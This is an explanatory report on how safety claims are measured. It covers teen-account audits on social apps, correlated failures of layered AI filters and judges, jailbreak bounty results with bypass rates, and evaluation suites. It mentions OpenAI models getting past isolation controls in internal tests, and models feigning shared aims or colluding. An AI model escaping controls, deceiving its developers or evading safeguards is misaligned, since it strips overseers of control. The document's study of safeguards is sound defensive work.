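In response to the 2026 audit, a TikTok spokesperson said that the company's teen accounts come with "over 50 preset safety features" and that an internal review had confirmed they were working. The researchers had tested 24 features on TikTok, and 12 had failed.

### What the audits leave unmeasured

Fairplay says it did not measure how often teenagers see harmful content or hear from adult strangers. The audits show whether a feature works, but not how many children a broken feature has hurt. A search filter that misses misspelled terms can still block correctly spelled ones, so it may prevent some harm despite its red rating.

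These tests don't give miss rates either. Under Fairplay's rules, a feature got a red rating if there was one easy way around it, whether it stopped half of all attempts or nearly all. Features that seem to be missing are even harder to judge. The 2026 team saw no warning screens over sensitive posts on Instagram, and Meta replied that sensitive posts may not have appeared in the team's feeds.

Snapchat's owner objected that the researchers were deliberately trying to bypass its protections and so did not represent typical users. That would be a good objection to an estimate of how often children come to harm, but it is weaker against a test of whether a safeguard works, because an adult looking for children to exploit isn't a typical user either. It also doesn't explain failures that occurred when nobody was trying to bypass the protections. For example, after a teen account had searched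 for material on eating disorders, TikTok suggested searches about how to pretend to eat.

A survey of teenagers by three advocacy groups comes closer to measuring harm. *Instagram Promised to Become Safer For Teens. Researchers Say It’s Not Working* (Alter, 2025) reports that nearly 60% of respondents aged 13 to 15 said they had encountered unsafe content and unwanted messages on Instagram in the previous six months. Meta called the survey "deeply subjective". Self-reports are subjective, but only teenagers can say which messages they didn't want. A more serious limitation is that the figure doesn't show whether Teen Accounts helped. That would require a comparison with similar teenagers who did not have them.

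Meta has since announced a 2026 agreement with US attorneys general, and said in the announcement that it will regularly evaluate how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences. If it publishes the rates and its methods, outsiders will be able to judge its claims about results much better than they can now.

### Applying the same test to AI systems

Chatbot developers have begun to publish similar lists. OpenAI says that over the past year it has strengthened its default protections for teenagers, introduced age prediction and expanded its parental controls. Outsiders could test each of these much as Edelson's team tested Instagram. They could test age prediction by recruiting people of known ages and reporting how many 15-year-olds the system treats as adults and how many adults it treats as children. They could test responses to a user in crisis by sending messages that are direct,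 vague, misspelled or in another language, and having clinicians judge the answers. A chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, so testers would need to send each one many times and report a rate instead of a pass or fail.

Parental controls also need testing from the parent's side. On Instagram, Fairplay's supervising accounts showed no sign that the linked teen accounts had received violent or self-harm material. A parent seeing this might reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong.

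Safeguards inside AI companies can fail too. During internal tests in 2026, OpenAI's models got past isolation controls and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An accurate list of OpenAI's safeguards could still have included those controls.

### The numbers a feature list should carry

Test results also go out of date. In March 2025 Béjar found that an adult could start a private chat with a teenager by replying to their Instagram Story, four years after Meta announced that it was preventing such contact. Meta had fixed the flaw by April. In 2026 the researchers confirmed that adults could not start conversations with children who didn't follow them, although a child could still message an adult first and the adult could then reply freely. Engadget initially implied in *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* that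 this protection had failed, and later published a correction. Features can also get worse. Instagram promoted a reminder called Take a Break for years, but by 2025 it had disappeared from the settings.

A company that advertises a list of safety features should state how many it tested, when it tested them and how many worked. In the most recent independent tests of Instagram, conducted between December 2025 and June 2026, 10 of the 29 features tested worked and were easy enough for a child to use.

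## Does each added filter or monitor make a system safer?

The audits of social media apps tested features one at a time, but AI developers often run several safeguards on the same request, hoping one will catch what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. Safety researchers often compare it to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where every slice has holes but harm gets through only where the holes line up.

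The usual argument for adding layers is that their miss rates multiply. If one filter misses 10% of harmful requests, a second with the same miss rate should miss a tenth of those that got past the first, so the two together would miss 1%. Three filters would miss 0.1%, and five would miss 1 in 100,000. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend the calculation to ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single technique.

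A list of ten safeguards is consistent with both answers, which differ by a factor of a billion.

### The arithmetic for two layers

For two layers, three numbers determine the joint miss rate exactly. If p₁ and p₂ are the layers' own miss rates, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between their misses, then:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term comes from the multiplication argument, and the second corrects it for overlap. The correlation ρ is zero when one layer missing a case doesn't change the probability that the other misses it. It is 1 when both layers miss exactly the same cases, and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses.

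If two filters each miss 10% of the requests they should catch, the share that both miss depends on the correlation between their misses, ρ. That share is 1% if ρ is 0, 5.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 10% if ρ is 1. It is zero if ρ is about −0.11, because the filters then never miss the same request.

However correlated the layers' failures are, the joint miss rate can't be higher than the best layer's own, because a request that gets past every layer must get past the best one. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proves this along with a less reassuring result about common causes. Suppose every layer fails at once in 1% of cases, perhaps because all the filters rely on the same faulty definition of harm. Three otherwise independent layers that each miss 10% then have a joint miss rate of up to 1.1%. With ten layers the figure is still 1.0%. Adding more layers can't reduce the rate to one in a thousand,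 so a developer that needs that rate has to deal with the common cause first.

The most useful number for deciding whether to add a second filter is its miss rate on the cases the first filter missed. Its overall miss rate is a poor substitute because it is based mostly on cases the first filter already stops.

### A test on the actions of AI agents

AI agents are models that can use software tools, so a bad decision can delete a database or publish a password. Developers therefore add safeguards that check an agent's proposed action before it runs. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five such safeguards on 1,119 example actions, 560 of which were labeled as actions to block. One safeguard was a layer of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The other four were AI judges, general chat models that read the action and give a verdict.

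Two of the judges, both Claude models from Anthropic, each missed 59 of the 560 actions, or 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action about 6 times, but they did so 29 times. The rules alone missed 75 actions, more than either judge. But when Yang combined the rules with one of these two judges, only 7 actions got past both.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
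|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.3 |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.1 |

With these figures, the formula gives a ρ of about 0.43 for the two judges and about −0.02 for the rules and the first judge. The second judge missed about half of the 59 actions that the first had missed, while the rules missed 12% of them. Anyone choosing a second layer by its individual score would have picked the second judge and ended up with four times as many missed actions as with the rules.

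The last column is Yang's own measure. It gives the number of independent layers, each with the average miss rate of the real ones, that would produce the measured joint miss rate. The average here is the geometric mean, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). Dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of this average gives the number of layers:

- Two judges: ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3
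- Rules and one judge: ln 0.0125 ÷ ln 0.119 ≈ 2.1

A developer with the two judges could truthfully claim two layers while getting the benefit of 1.3. The result for the rules and the judge is slightly above two because that pair missed 7 actions rather than the 8 expected from multiplication, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% intervals are 1.2 to 1.5 for the two judges and 1.7 to 2.5 for the rules and the judge, so the gap between the pairs is probably real.

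This measure describes how much filters' errors overlap, not how accurate the filters are. Two filters that each miss 60% of harmful requests count as two full layers if their errors are independent, even though 36% of harmful requests get past both.

Using a judge from another company didn't help much. Yang paired a DeepSeek model with each of the four original judges on two of the three sets of examples, and every pair was worth between 1.3 and 1.4 layers.

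### When a better layer adds nothing

Yang also looked at the effect of improving a layer. Adding a pack of rules about cloud computing cut the rule layer's own miss rate by 20%, from 13.9% to 11.1%. These figures use a stricter definition than those in the table, because an action counts as caught only if a safeguard blocks it outright, and not if it is sent to a human reviewer.

Yang added the rules to every possible set of three of the four judges. Across these four sets, the original rules caught 86 actions that the three judges had let through, and the improved rules caught the same 86. The judges were already catching nearly everything that the new rules caught. The pack would help a business that relied on the rules alone, but it gave no extra protection to one that also ran three of these judges. Adding the fourth judge instead of the rules caught 22 actions across the same four sets.

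One judge's miss rate depended heavily on whether referrals to human review counted as catches. The judge, a model recorded as GPT-5.5, referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure is only justified if somebody reads the referrals and stops the actions. Five of Yang's conclusions also changed with the definition, and each was more favourable to this judge when referrals counted as catches.

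Yang did not test the safeguards against an attacker who adapted to them, and someone who knows the rules could write a dangerous action that matches none of them. The rules also come from Yang's own software project, which had used two of the three sets of examples to develop them. On the third set, which covers cloud systems and similar topics, the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions. Even if its errors were fully independent of the other layer's, a layer with that miss rate would let through about half of what the other layer misses.

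Yang then tried examples from another research team, on which every safeguard missed most of the dangerous actions. Rules paired with a judge fell about midway between complete overlap and independence, and pairs of judges were closer to complete overlap. Rules still added more than a second judge did, but the near-perfect multiplication in the main results may not carry over to other settings. Yang doesn't claim to have established independence even in the main results, because a formal test failed to confirm it.

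### Why safeguards miss the same cases

Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they hoped to make critical systems reliable by having several people write the same program separately and letting the programs vote. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students didn't communicate, and every program passed 200 preliminary tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

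Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the preliminary tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million random cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

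Most of the failures came from a geometry mistake. The programs had to work out whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Changing the programming language did not prevent the mistake. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs had some failures, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same cases.

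One explanation is that some cases are hard for every safeguard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a model of this that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests are hard, and two filters each miss half of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each filter then misses 5% of harmful requests overall, and multiplying these rates gives an estimated joint miss rate of 0.25%. But all the misses are among the hard requests. Even if the filters' errors on any given hard request are independent, both miss a quarter of the hard ones, which is 2.5% of all harmful requests and ten times the estimate.

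The filters in this example share no code, data or designer, yet ρ is about 0.47, close to the figure for Yang's two judges. In general, the joint miss rate equals the product of the two filters' miss rates plus the covariance between their chances of missing each case. The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for one filter tend to be hard for the other.

Ghanem suggests that shared training makes this worse. Models trained on the same public data, even by different companies, may learn to treat the same patterns as normal, so one model may miss a flaw for the same reason that another produced it. The full claim covers AI systems that write, defend and test the same software, and Ghanem presents it as a hypothesis that nobody has directly measured.

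If the filters miss the same requests because of shared training, a developer could reduce the overlap by choosing a filter with a different origin. That would help less if the requests are simply hard for any filter of the same general kind to recognise. Yang tried to separate the two explanations and found that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the measure of difficulty and the definition of a miss. The rest may have another cause, but the data don't show that it is shared training.

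Dung and Mai consider a similar problem in alignment techniques, methods for making an AI system behave as its developers intend. They compare seven techniques against seven failure modes, or conditions in which a technique might stop working. In one, a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims. In another, judging an answer to a task is no easier than producing one.

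Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current practice: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and training a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor. The first is vulnerable to five of the seven failure modes, and the other two are vulnerable to those five plus the risk that AI systems collude. A developer that used all three could count three safeguards, but any one of the five shared failure modes might cause all three to fail.

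Other combinations of techniques share fewer failure modes. In one technique, two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. In another, developers detect and change a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai find only one failure mode that clearly affects both, which is that a model may behave well in training but generalise badly to new situations. Whether the two techniques work well together is still an open question.

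Dung and Mai base these comparisons on argument and call them exploratory. Their table identifies failure modes that two techniques share, but not how likely those conditions are or how often both techniques would fail in them, so it can't be used to calculate ρ. It is more useful for deciding which combinations to test.

### Seven safeguards under attack

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) reports tests of seven safeguards, separately and together, against automated attacks that adapt. The safeguards included text filters, monitors that read the model's internal activity, measures that change how the model produces its answer, and a guard model that classifies requests and answers. The main test used Vicuna-7B, a small open model chosen because it refuses relatively few requests on its own.

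Attacks on the unprotected model succeeded 74% of the time. When seven safeguards were tested one at a time, five left the rate between 72% and 75%, a sixth lowered it to 65%, and the seventh, a guard model, lowered it to 3%. All seven together lowered it to 2%, but the difference from the guard model alone was too small to distinguish from chance. The guard model provided nearly all the protection against these attacks, but a different type of attack, with about a thirtieth of the search effort, got past it 19% of the time.

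Alotaibi and Ahmed also removed the guard model and attacked the remaining six safeguards together. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. Testing each safeguard separately and counting the requests that got past all six would have predicted 47%, so the combination achieved less than half of the expected improvement. The researchers also tested four pairs, and no pair did better than its stronger member.

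Testing safeguards separately can overstate a system's safety. An attacker can look for a request that gets past all of them at once, so testers also measure the effort needed to defeat the complete system. A safeguard that changes a request or the model's instructions also changes what later safeguards have to check. The formula for two layers holds only for miss rates measured on the same requests under the same conditions.

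A high correlation between two safeguards can reveal a shared weakness, but it can also mean that neither is doing anything. When the researchers ran the safeguards on the same 800 attack requests, two of them had a correlation of exactly 1 because both passed every request to the model, which responded as it would have without them.

Even with no safeguards, separate runs of the same attack tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that. The difficulty of getting an answer to each request explained 71% of the correlation among the six weaker safeguards on this model, but only 34% on a second model, Llama 2. Both models date from 2023 and are much weaker than current ones, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to today's products.

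### Why false refusals accumulate

Adding filters can block more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones, because a request gets through only if no filter blocks it. Suppose five filters each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.98⁵ of harmless requests, or about 9.6%. The total could be as low as 2% if all five block the same requests, and as high as 10% if no two block the same one.

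A new filter that works very differently from the existing ones is therefore more likely to catch what they miss, but also more likely to wrongly refuse requests they would have allowed.

Out of a million requests, the invented system from earlier let 30 harmful ones through and turned away about 20,000 harmless ones. If a second system had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would stop about 29 of those 30 and turn away another 19,600 harmless requests. If the two systems' errors overlapped as much as those of Yang's two judges, the second would stop only about half of the 30. Turning away more harmless requests to stop at most 30 harmful ones may be worthwhile if the harmful ones concern weapons, but it is much harder to justify if they concern swearing.

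Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often a system with safeguards refuses harmless requests, using 100 written as counterparts to the harmful ones. The unprotected model refused 8. With one safeguard at a time, the number ranged from 8 to 39. Counting every request refused in at least one of these separate tests gives an estimated refusal rate of 60% for the combined safeguards. When all seven safeguards ran together, the measured rate was 83%.

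The composed estimate was lower than the 0.81 expected if the safeguards refused requests independently, because they often refused the same ones. But the estimate left out the effects of running the safeguards together. Two of them change how the model answers instead of simply blocking requests, and in combination with the others they led to refusals that no safeguard had caused alone, on 23 of the 100 requests.

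The other combinations also performed poorly. Without the guard model, the remaining six safeguards reduced successful attacks from 74% to 57% but raised false refusals from 8% to 82%. All seven safeguards together refused 398 of the 400 harmless requests in another set. With Llama 2, which refuses more readily even without safeguards, the seven stopped every attack and refused every harmless request.

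These figures are much worse than ordinary users would see with a well-tuned product, because the test requests resembled harmful ones and the researchers did not try to tune the combined system for everyday use. They had set several safeguards to block only 1% of general instructions, but with one of those safeguards the system refused 26 of the 100 test requests.

A developer can reduce false refusals by blocking a request only when two filters agree, but a harmful request then gets through if either filter misses it. A developer can also make individual filters less sensitive, as the engineer in the earlier example did. Adding a layer can lead to changes like these, and the new layer may then replace some of the protection the old ones gave.

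### The case for adding layers

Correlation reduces the gain from an extra layer but doesn't eliminate it. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second safeguard reduces successful attacks if it blocks any that the first lets through. Yang's two judges overlapped heavily, but using both still cut missed actions from 59 to 29. For a safeguard against serious harm, halving the misses is a large improvement, even if it is much smaller than multiplying the judges' miss rates would suggest.

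Ron and colleagues also found a benefit despite the shared mistakes. They formed every group of three from their 48 programs and let each group decide by majority vote. Single programs failed an average of 387 times in a million cases, while groups of three averaged 131 failures. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of the single-program failures. But protecting against one unexpectedly bad component is a good reason to have several. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because at least two of their three programs were wrong on the same cases.

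These figures are for voting, so they don't predict how well filters combine in a series, where any one of them can block a request. A series of filters does protect against a breakdown in a similar way. If an update disables one filter, another that had been adding almost nothing may be the only one still working. Tests with every filter running don't show this benefit, but a developer can measure it by switching off each filter in turn.

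The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports layering safeguards, with some reservations. Bengio and colleagues report progress since January 2025 in developing AI systems with several effective layers, such as models that are trained to refuse harmful requests and also have input and output filters, but they add that attackers still succeed at a high rate. They compare the approach to controlling infectious disease with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone.

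Those three measures work in different ways, and so do some of the safeguards outside the AI system that Bengio and colleagues give as examples. A company that sells synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Its screening doesn't depend on whether a chatbot recognised a disguised question earlier, so the two safeguards have fewer reasons to fail together than two filters reading the same text. But DNA screening doesn't stop cyberattacks, so a developer worried about both biological threats and cyberattacks can count it as a layer only against the biological threats.

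Yang recommends choosing layers that work by different mechanisms and then measuring them together. To measure what a new filter adds, a developer can run the same harmful and harmless requests through the system with and without it, and report how many more of each kind are blocked with the filter in place. If the threat model includes attackers, the developer needs to give them a chance to adapt to the new version before measuring the difference.

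## What does a number of red-teaming hours show?

Hours in a red-teaming report can measure either the time testers spent attacking a system or the time they needed to defeat its safeguards. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had spent 1,736 hours attacking its newest filters. A company can increase that figure by hiring more testers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that an expert needed a little over 7 hours to defeat the safeguards of one leading system. This figure measures the system itself, so if equally good testers needed 70 hours the next year, the safeguards would have become harder to beat.

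The number of hours spent red-teaming is evidence about a system only when the developer also reports what the testers found. If the hypothetical developer's testers had found a new universal bypass every day during their 4,000 hours, that would be alarming, and the most favourable result would be that they found none.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose testers find universal bypasses at a constant average rate of λ (the Greek letter lambda) per hour, and each hour's luck is independent of the rest. The probability that they find none in T hours is then:

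P(no bypass in T hours) = e^(−λT)

The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which a clean record would have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/T. Researchers use the same calculation for the miles that automated cars drive without a crash.

If red-teamers spend 3,000 hours without finding a bypass, the upper bound on the bypass rate is one per 1,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test record can't show that. If hostile users spent a million hours on the system, they would succeed about 1,000 times at the upper-bound rate.

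For universal bypasses, the first success matters most, because whoever finds it can reuse it or publish it. If finding one takes 1,000 hours on average, 100 attackers working ten hours each would on average find one. The damage then depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes the problem, which a count of testing hours doesn't measure.

### Anthropic's first programme and the public demonstration

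Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on examples that a model generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. In the original design, one filter reads the user's request and another reads the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested a prototype. The company invited 405 of 800 applicants to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 per successful report. About 183 people actively took part over two months.

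Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" of red-teaming is conservative. The researchers estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, from usage logs adjusted using participants' reports. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Nine contained more than six answers at that standard. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained more than five. The questions also differed in difficulty, with the hardest answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. An easier list would therefore have made the same filters look worse.

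The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. One report seemed at first to contain a universal bypass, but a software error had let up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) reach the user after the filter had flagged an answer. The researchers attributed this to the surrounding software and didn't count it against the filters. That makes sense in a study of filters, but a claim about the whole system should include the failure, since an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed.

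In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system protected by these filters for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal bypass and that another's method was borderline.

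This result is consistent with the earlier one. Finding no universal bypass in 3,000 hours still allows for a rate of up to one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the public would have found 3.7 in 3,700 hours, and it found one or two. A reader who had worked out this limit in advance would not have been surprised, though the comparison is rough because the questions and perhaps the filters differed.

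Simon Willison, a software developer, objected at the time that the goal was too narrow, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal concerning gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose the goal because they are mainly worried about novices, who can't check the answers they get and need detailed help with nearly every step of a long process. With a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, a novice would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, though, and people can try again. Developers can satisfy both sides by publishing the partial successes, as Anthropic did here.

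### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports similar bounty programmes on four systems. The first is a later version of the original design. The second uses a filter that reads each answer together with the request. The third saves money by having a cheap filter pass suspicious exchanges to a better one. The fourth replaces the cheap filter with a monitor of the model's internal activity.

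The researchers call a bypass "high-risk" if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | High-risk bypasses per 100,000 attempts | Bypasses that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
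| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None in the bounty |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

The prototype of the original design survived the first programme. Anthropic then made the design practical to use, and testers, attacking it for longer, broke it four times.

The final system has the lowest rate of high-risk bypasses, but that rate is based on a single bypass. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk bypasses, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Testers found no universal bypass of the final system in 1,736 hours, but this is weaker evidence than the prototype's clean record because it only rules out rates above one per 580 hours. The improvement in false refusals is much clearer. The final system would have refused 0.05% of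 real traffic in a month-long trial, compared with 44% for the prototype.

CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, describes the 1,700 hours of red-teaming as the first test in which Anthropic's method had no universal bypasses. But Sharma and colleagues had already reported zero a year earlier, after a longer search. CNAS adds that testers still found narrower bypasses.

### Where the assumptions fail

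The 3/T bound assumes a constant rate. If people in the public demonstration spread their hours evenly over the week, the first five days contained about 2,640 hours and no complete successes, which would have given a bound of 1.1 complete successes per 1,000 hours. There were four in the last two days, in about 1,060 hours, which is more than three times that rate. Participants had been learning, they had to pass the questions in order, and Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day.

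A total also doesn't show how long each person kept trying. Participants averaged 11 hours each in the demonstration and about 26 in the first programme. The one bypass that worked on all eight questions against the second system in the table took 100 hours to find. A thousand people trying for an hour each would spend 1,000 hours in total and might never find a bypass like that.

The attempts are also not independent. Testers of the final system made one attempt about every 32 seconds, so many of them were probably small variations on the same idea. Counting people rather than attempts may be safer. If none of 183 testers succeeds, up to 1.6% of similar people still might, or 160 in 10,000.

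The testers may also differ from real attackers. Nobody in the bounty fully defeated the two-stage system in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal bypasses, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Pay may partly explain the difference. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first programme, about $20 per estimated hour. It paid participants once they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

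Some differences make the tests harder on the safeguards than real attacks would be. In its demonstration, Anthropic told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could have updated them in a live product.

### The hours behind Claude Fable 5

The bound applies only to the system that testers attacked. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 describes a public bounty in which testers attacked Claude Opus 4.8, an older model with cybersecurity safeguards similar to Fable's. They made about 100,000 attempts, which the company puts at "on the order of 1,000 hours". They found no universal bypass, but they did find two methods that each worked on a single task. A separate private competition on Fable itself had received 2,000 submissions, none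 successful, and Anthropic doesn't give hours for it.

If 1,000 hours of red-teaming produce no successful attack, that rules out success rates above one per 333 hours. Anthropic gives two further reasons for caution: participants couldn't fully automate their attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked.

These details dropped out as the figure spread. SecurityWeek described a bug bounty of over 1,000 hours, and eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* said that Fable 5 itself had gone through more than 1,000 hours of external red-teaming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), dated 12 June, cited "thousands of hours in total" by governments, outside firms and the company's own staff. Anthropic had just suspended the model, three days after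 release, because the US government had ordered it to cut off foreign users. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the order reportedly followed warnings that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards.

The Amazon researchers' method was narrow, so Anthropic could still truthfully write that nobody had found a universal bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws without any bypass. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but causes more false refusals in ordinary programming. US government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong.

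The system card contains better evidence than the number of hours. Anthropic had an automated attacker try to make each model complete a set of short hacking tasks. The attacker could back up and try again after being blocked, and it succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. These rates don't show what a cleverer attacker would achieve.

### How long experts need

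The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives figures for the effort needed to defeat safeguards. The Institute's testers have found universal bypasses in every system they have tested. For two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, they measured how long an expert took to get answers to forbidden questions about biology. The expert needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long.

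This comparison is strong evidence of progress in one area, although it involves only two systems. The expert beat the first with a publicly known method but had to invent a new one for the second. If someone published the new method and the developer didn't fix the weakness it exploits, the next attacker might need only minutes to beat the second system too.

Companies protect some subjects much better than others. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies describes one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. The Institute also found that more capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak, and attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into defences.

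In a more recent cybersecurity test, the Institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal bypass of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The bypass worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the system before the update, and it is not known whether the update worked.

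With Fable 5, the Institute's testers needed a few hours to get answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably. The Institute warned against comparing these times with its other results, because the testing period was short and its staff were still adapting their methods to long tasks.

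Using the same test on every model avoids some of these problems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably defeat each of four models, and found more than a hundredfold difference between them. For the strongest two, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no universal bypass below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower bound, so, like a clean record, it doesn't show how much more an attacker would need to spend.

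### What to publish with the hours

Vishwarupe and colleagues want researchers to list each safety claim with its scope, the evidence needed to check it, and any added uncertainty from limited access or later changes to the model. For a claim based on red-teaming hours, readers need at least the following:

- **Who the testers were.** A developer should give their number, their experience and how the hours were distributed among them. Ten specialists working for 100 hours each are a different test from 1,000 newcomers working for one.
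- **Pay and access.** This includes what a tester earned for a partial success, whether testers could automate their attacks, and how much they knew about the safeguards. Anthropic described the system's design to participants in its first programme, which made that test more demanding.
- **The target set.** Readers need to know the subjects, the number of questions or tasks, and how complete an answer had to be to count.
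- **The stopping rule.** Had Anthropic planned a five-day demonstration, it would have reported that nobody got through. A developer could also restart the clock after every fix and publish only the last clean stretch.
- **Every failure found.** The list should include narrow bypasses, faults in the surrounding software, and successes by people outside the official programme.
- **Whether anyone retested the fixes.** Repeating the reported method is a start, but testers should also try to adapt it. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside firms in the Fable 5 card, had a method that worked against an earlier version of the safeguards, and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version.

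The categories of failure need stable definitions too. In its later card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" bypass. A reader can't compare that with "no universal bypass" without knowing how the two categories overlap. In June Anthropic proposed rating bypasses by how much capability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. It noted that the industry had no agreed standard.

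### How much a long search is worth

A long search by skilled and well-rewarded testers is informative. If the assumptions hold and a system's true rate is one universal bypass per 100 hours, the chance that testers find none in 3,000 hours is about one in ten trillion. The chance of finding none is 5% at one per 1,000 hours, 74% at one per 10,000, and 97% at one per 100,000.

A clean record therefore makes a weak system very unlikely. Someone who thought rates of one per 1,000 and one per 10,000 were equally likely should become about 94% confident of the lower rate. But the record barely helps to distinguish one per 10,000 from one per 100,000, a difference that may matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

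Adding hours lowers the bound slowly, because halving it takes twice as many hours. To show a rate below one per million hours, testers would need three million hours without a success, or 1,500 people working full time for a year. A developer would show more by paying a few of the best testers to continue until they succeed and publishing how long they took. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how to use this measure of effort to estimate risk.

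## Do more evaluations give better evidence of safety?

If red-teamers double their hours and still find no bypasses, the upper bound on the rate of bypasses halves. Doubling the number of evaluations can improve the evidence much less, because the tests in a suite often share a scoring method or a blind spot. A developer that runs 60 of them may learn little more than it would from two or three.

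*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. As of March 2024, people evaluating the leading models had used only 12 of them.

### How sixty tests can be worth two

Suppose each test gives a score equal to the model's true level of safety plus an error. The errors are all of the same typical size, and any two of them have the same correlation, r. Averaging n such scores is then as precise as averaging this many independent ones:

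effective number of tests = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each error has variance σ², the average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. If the errors are correlated, each one also tends to move with the other n − 1, which raises the variance of the average to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is σ² divided by this variance.

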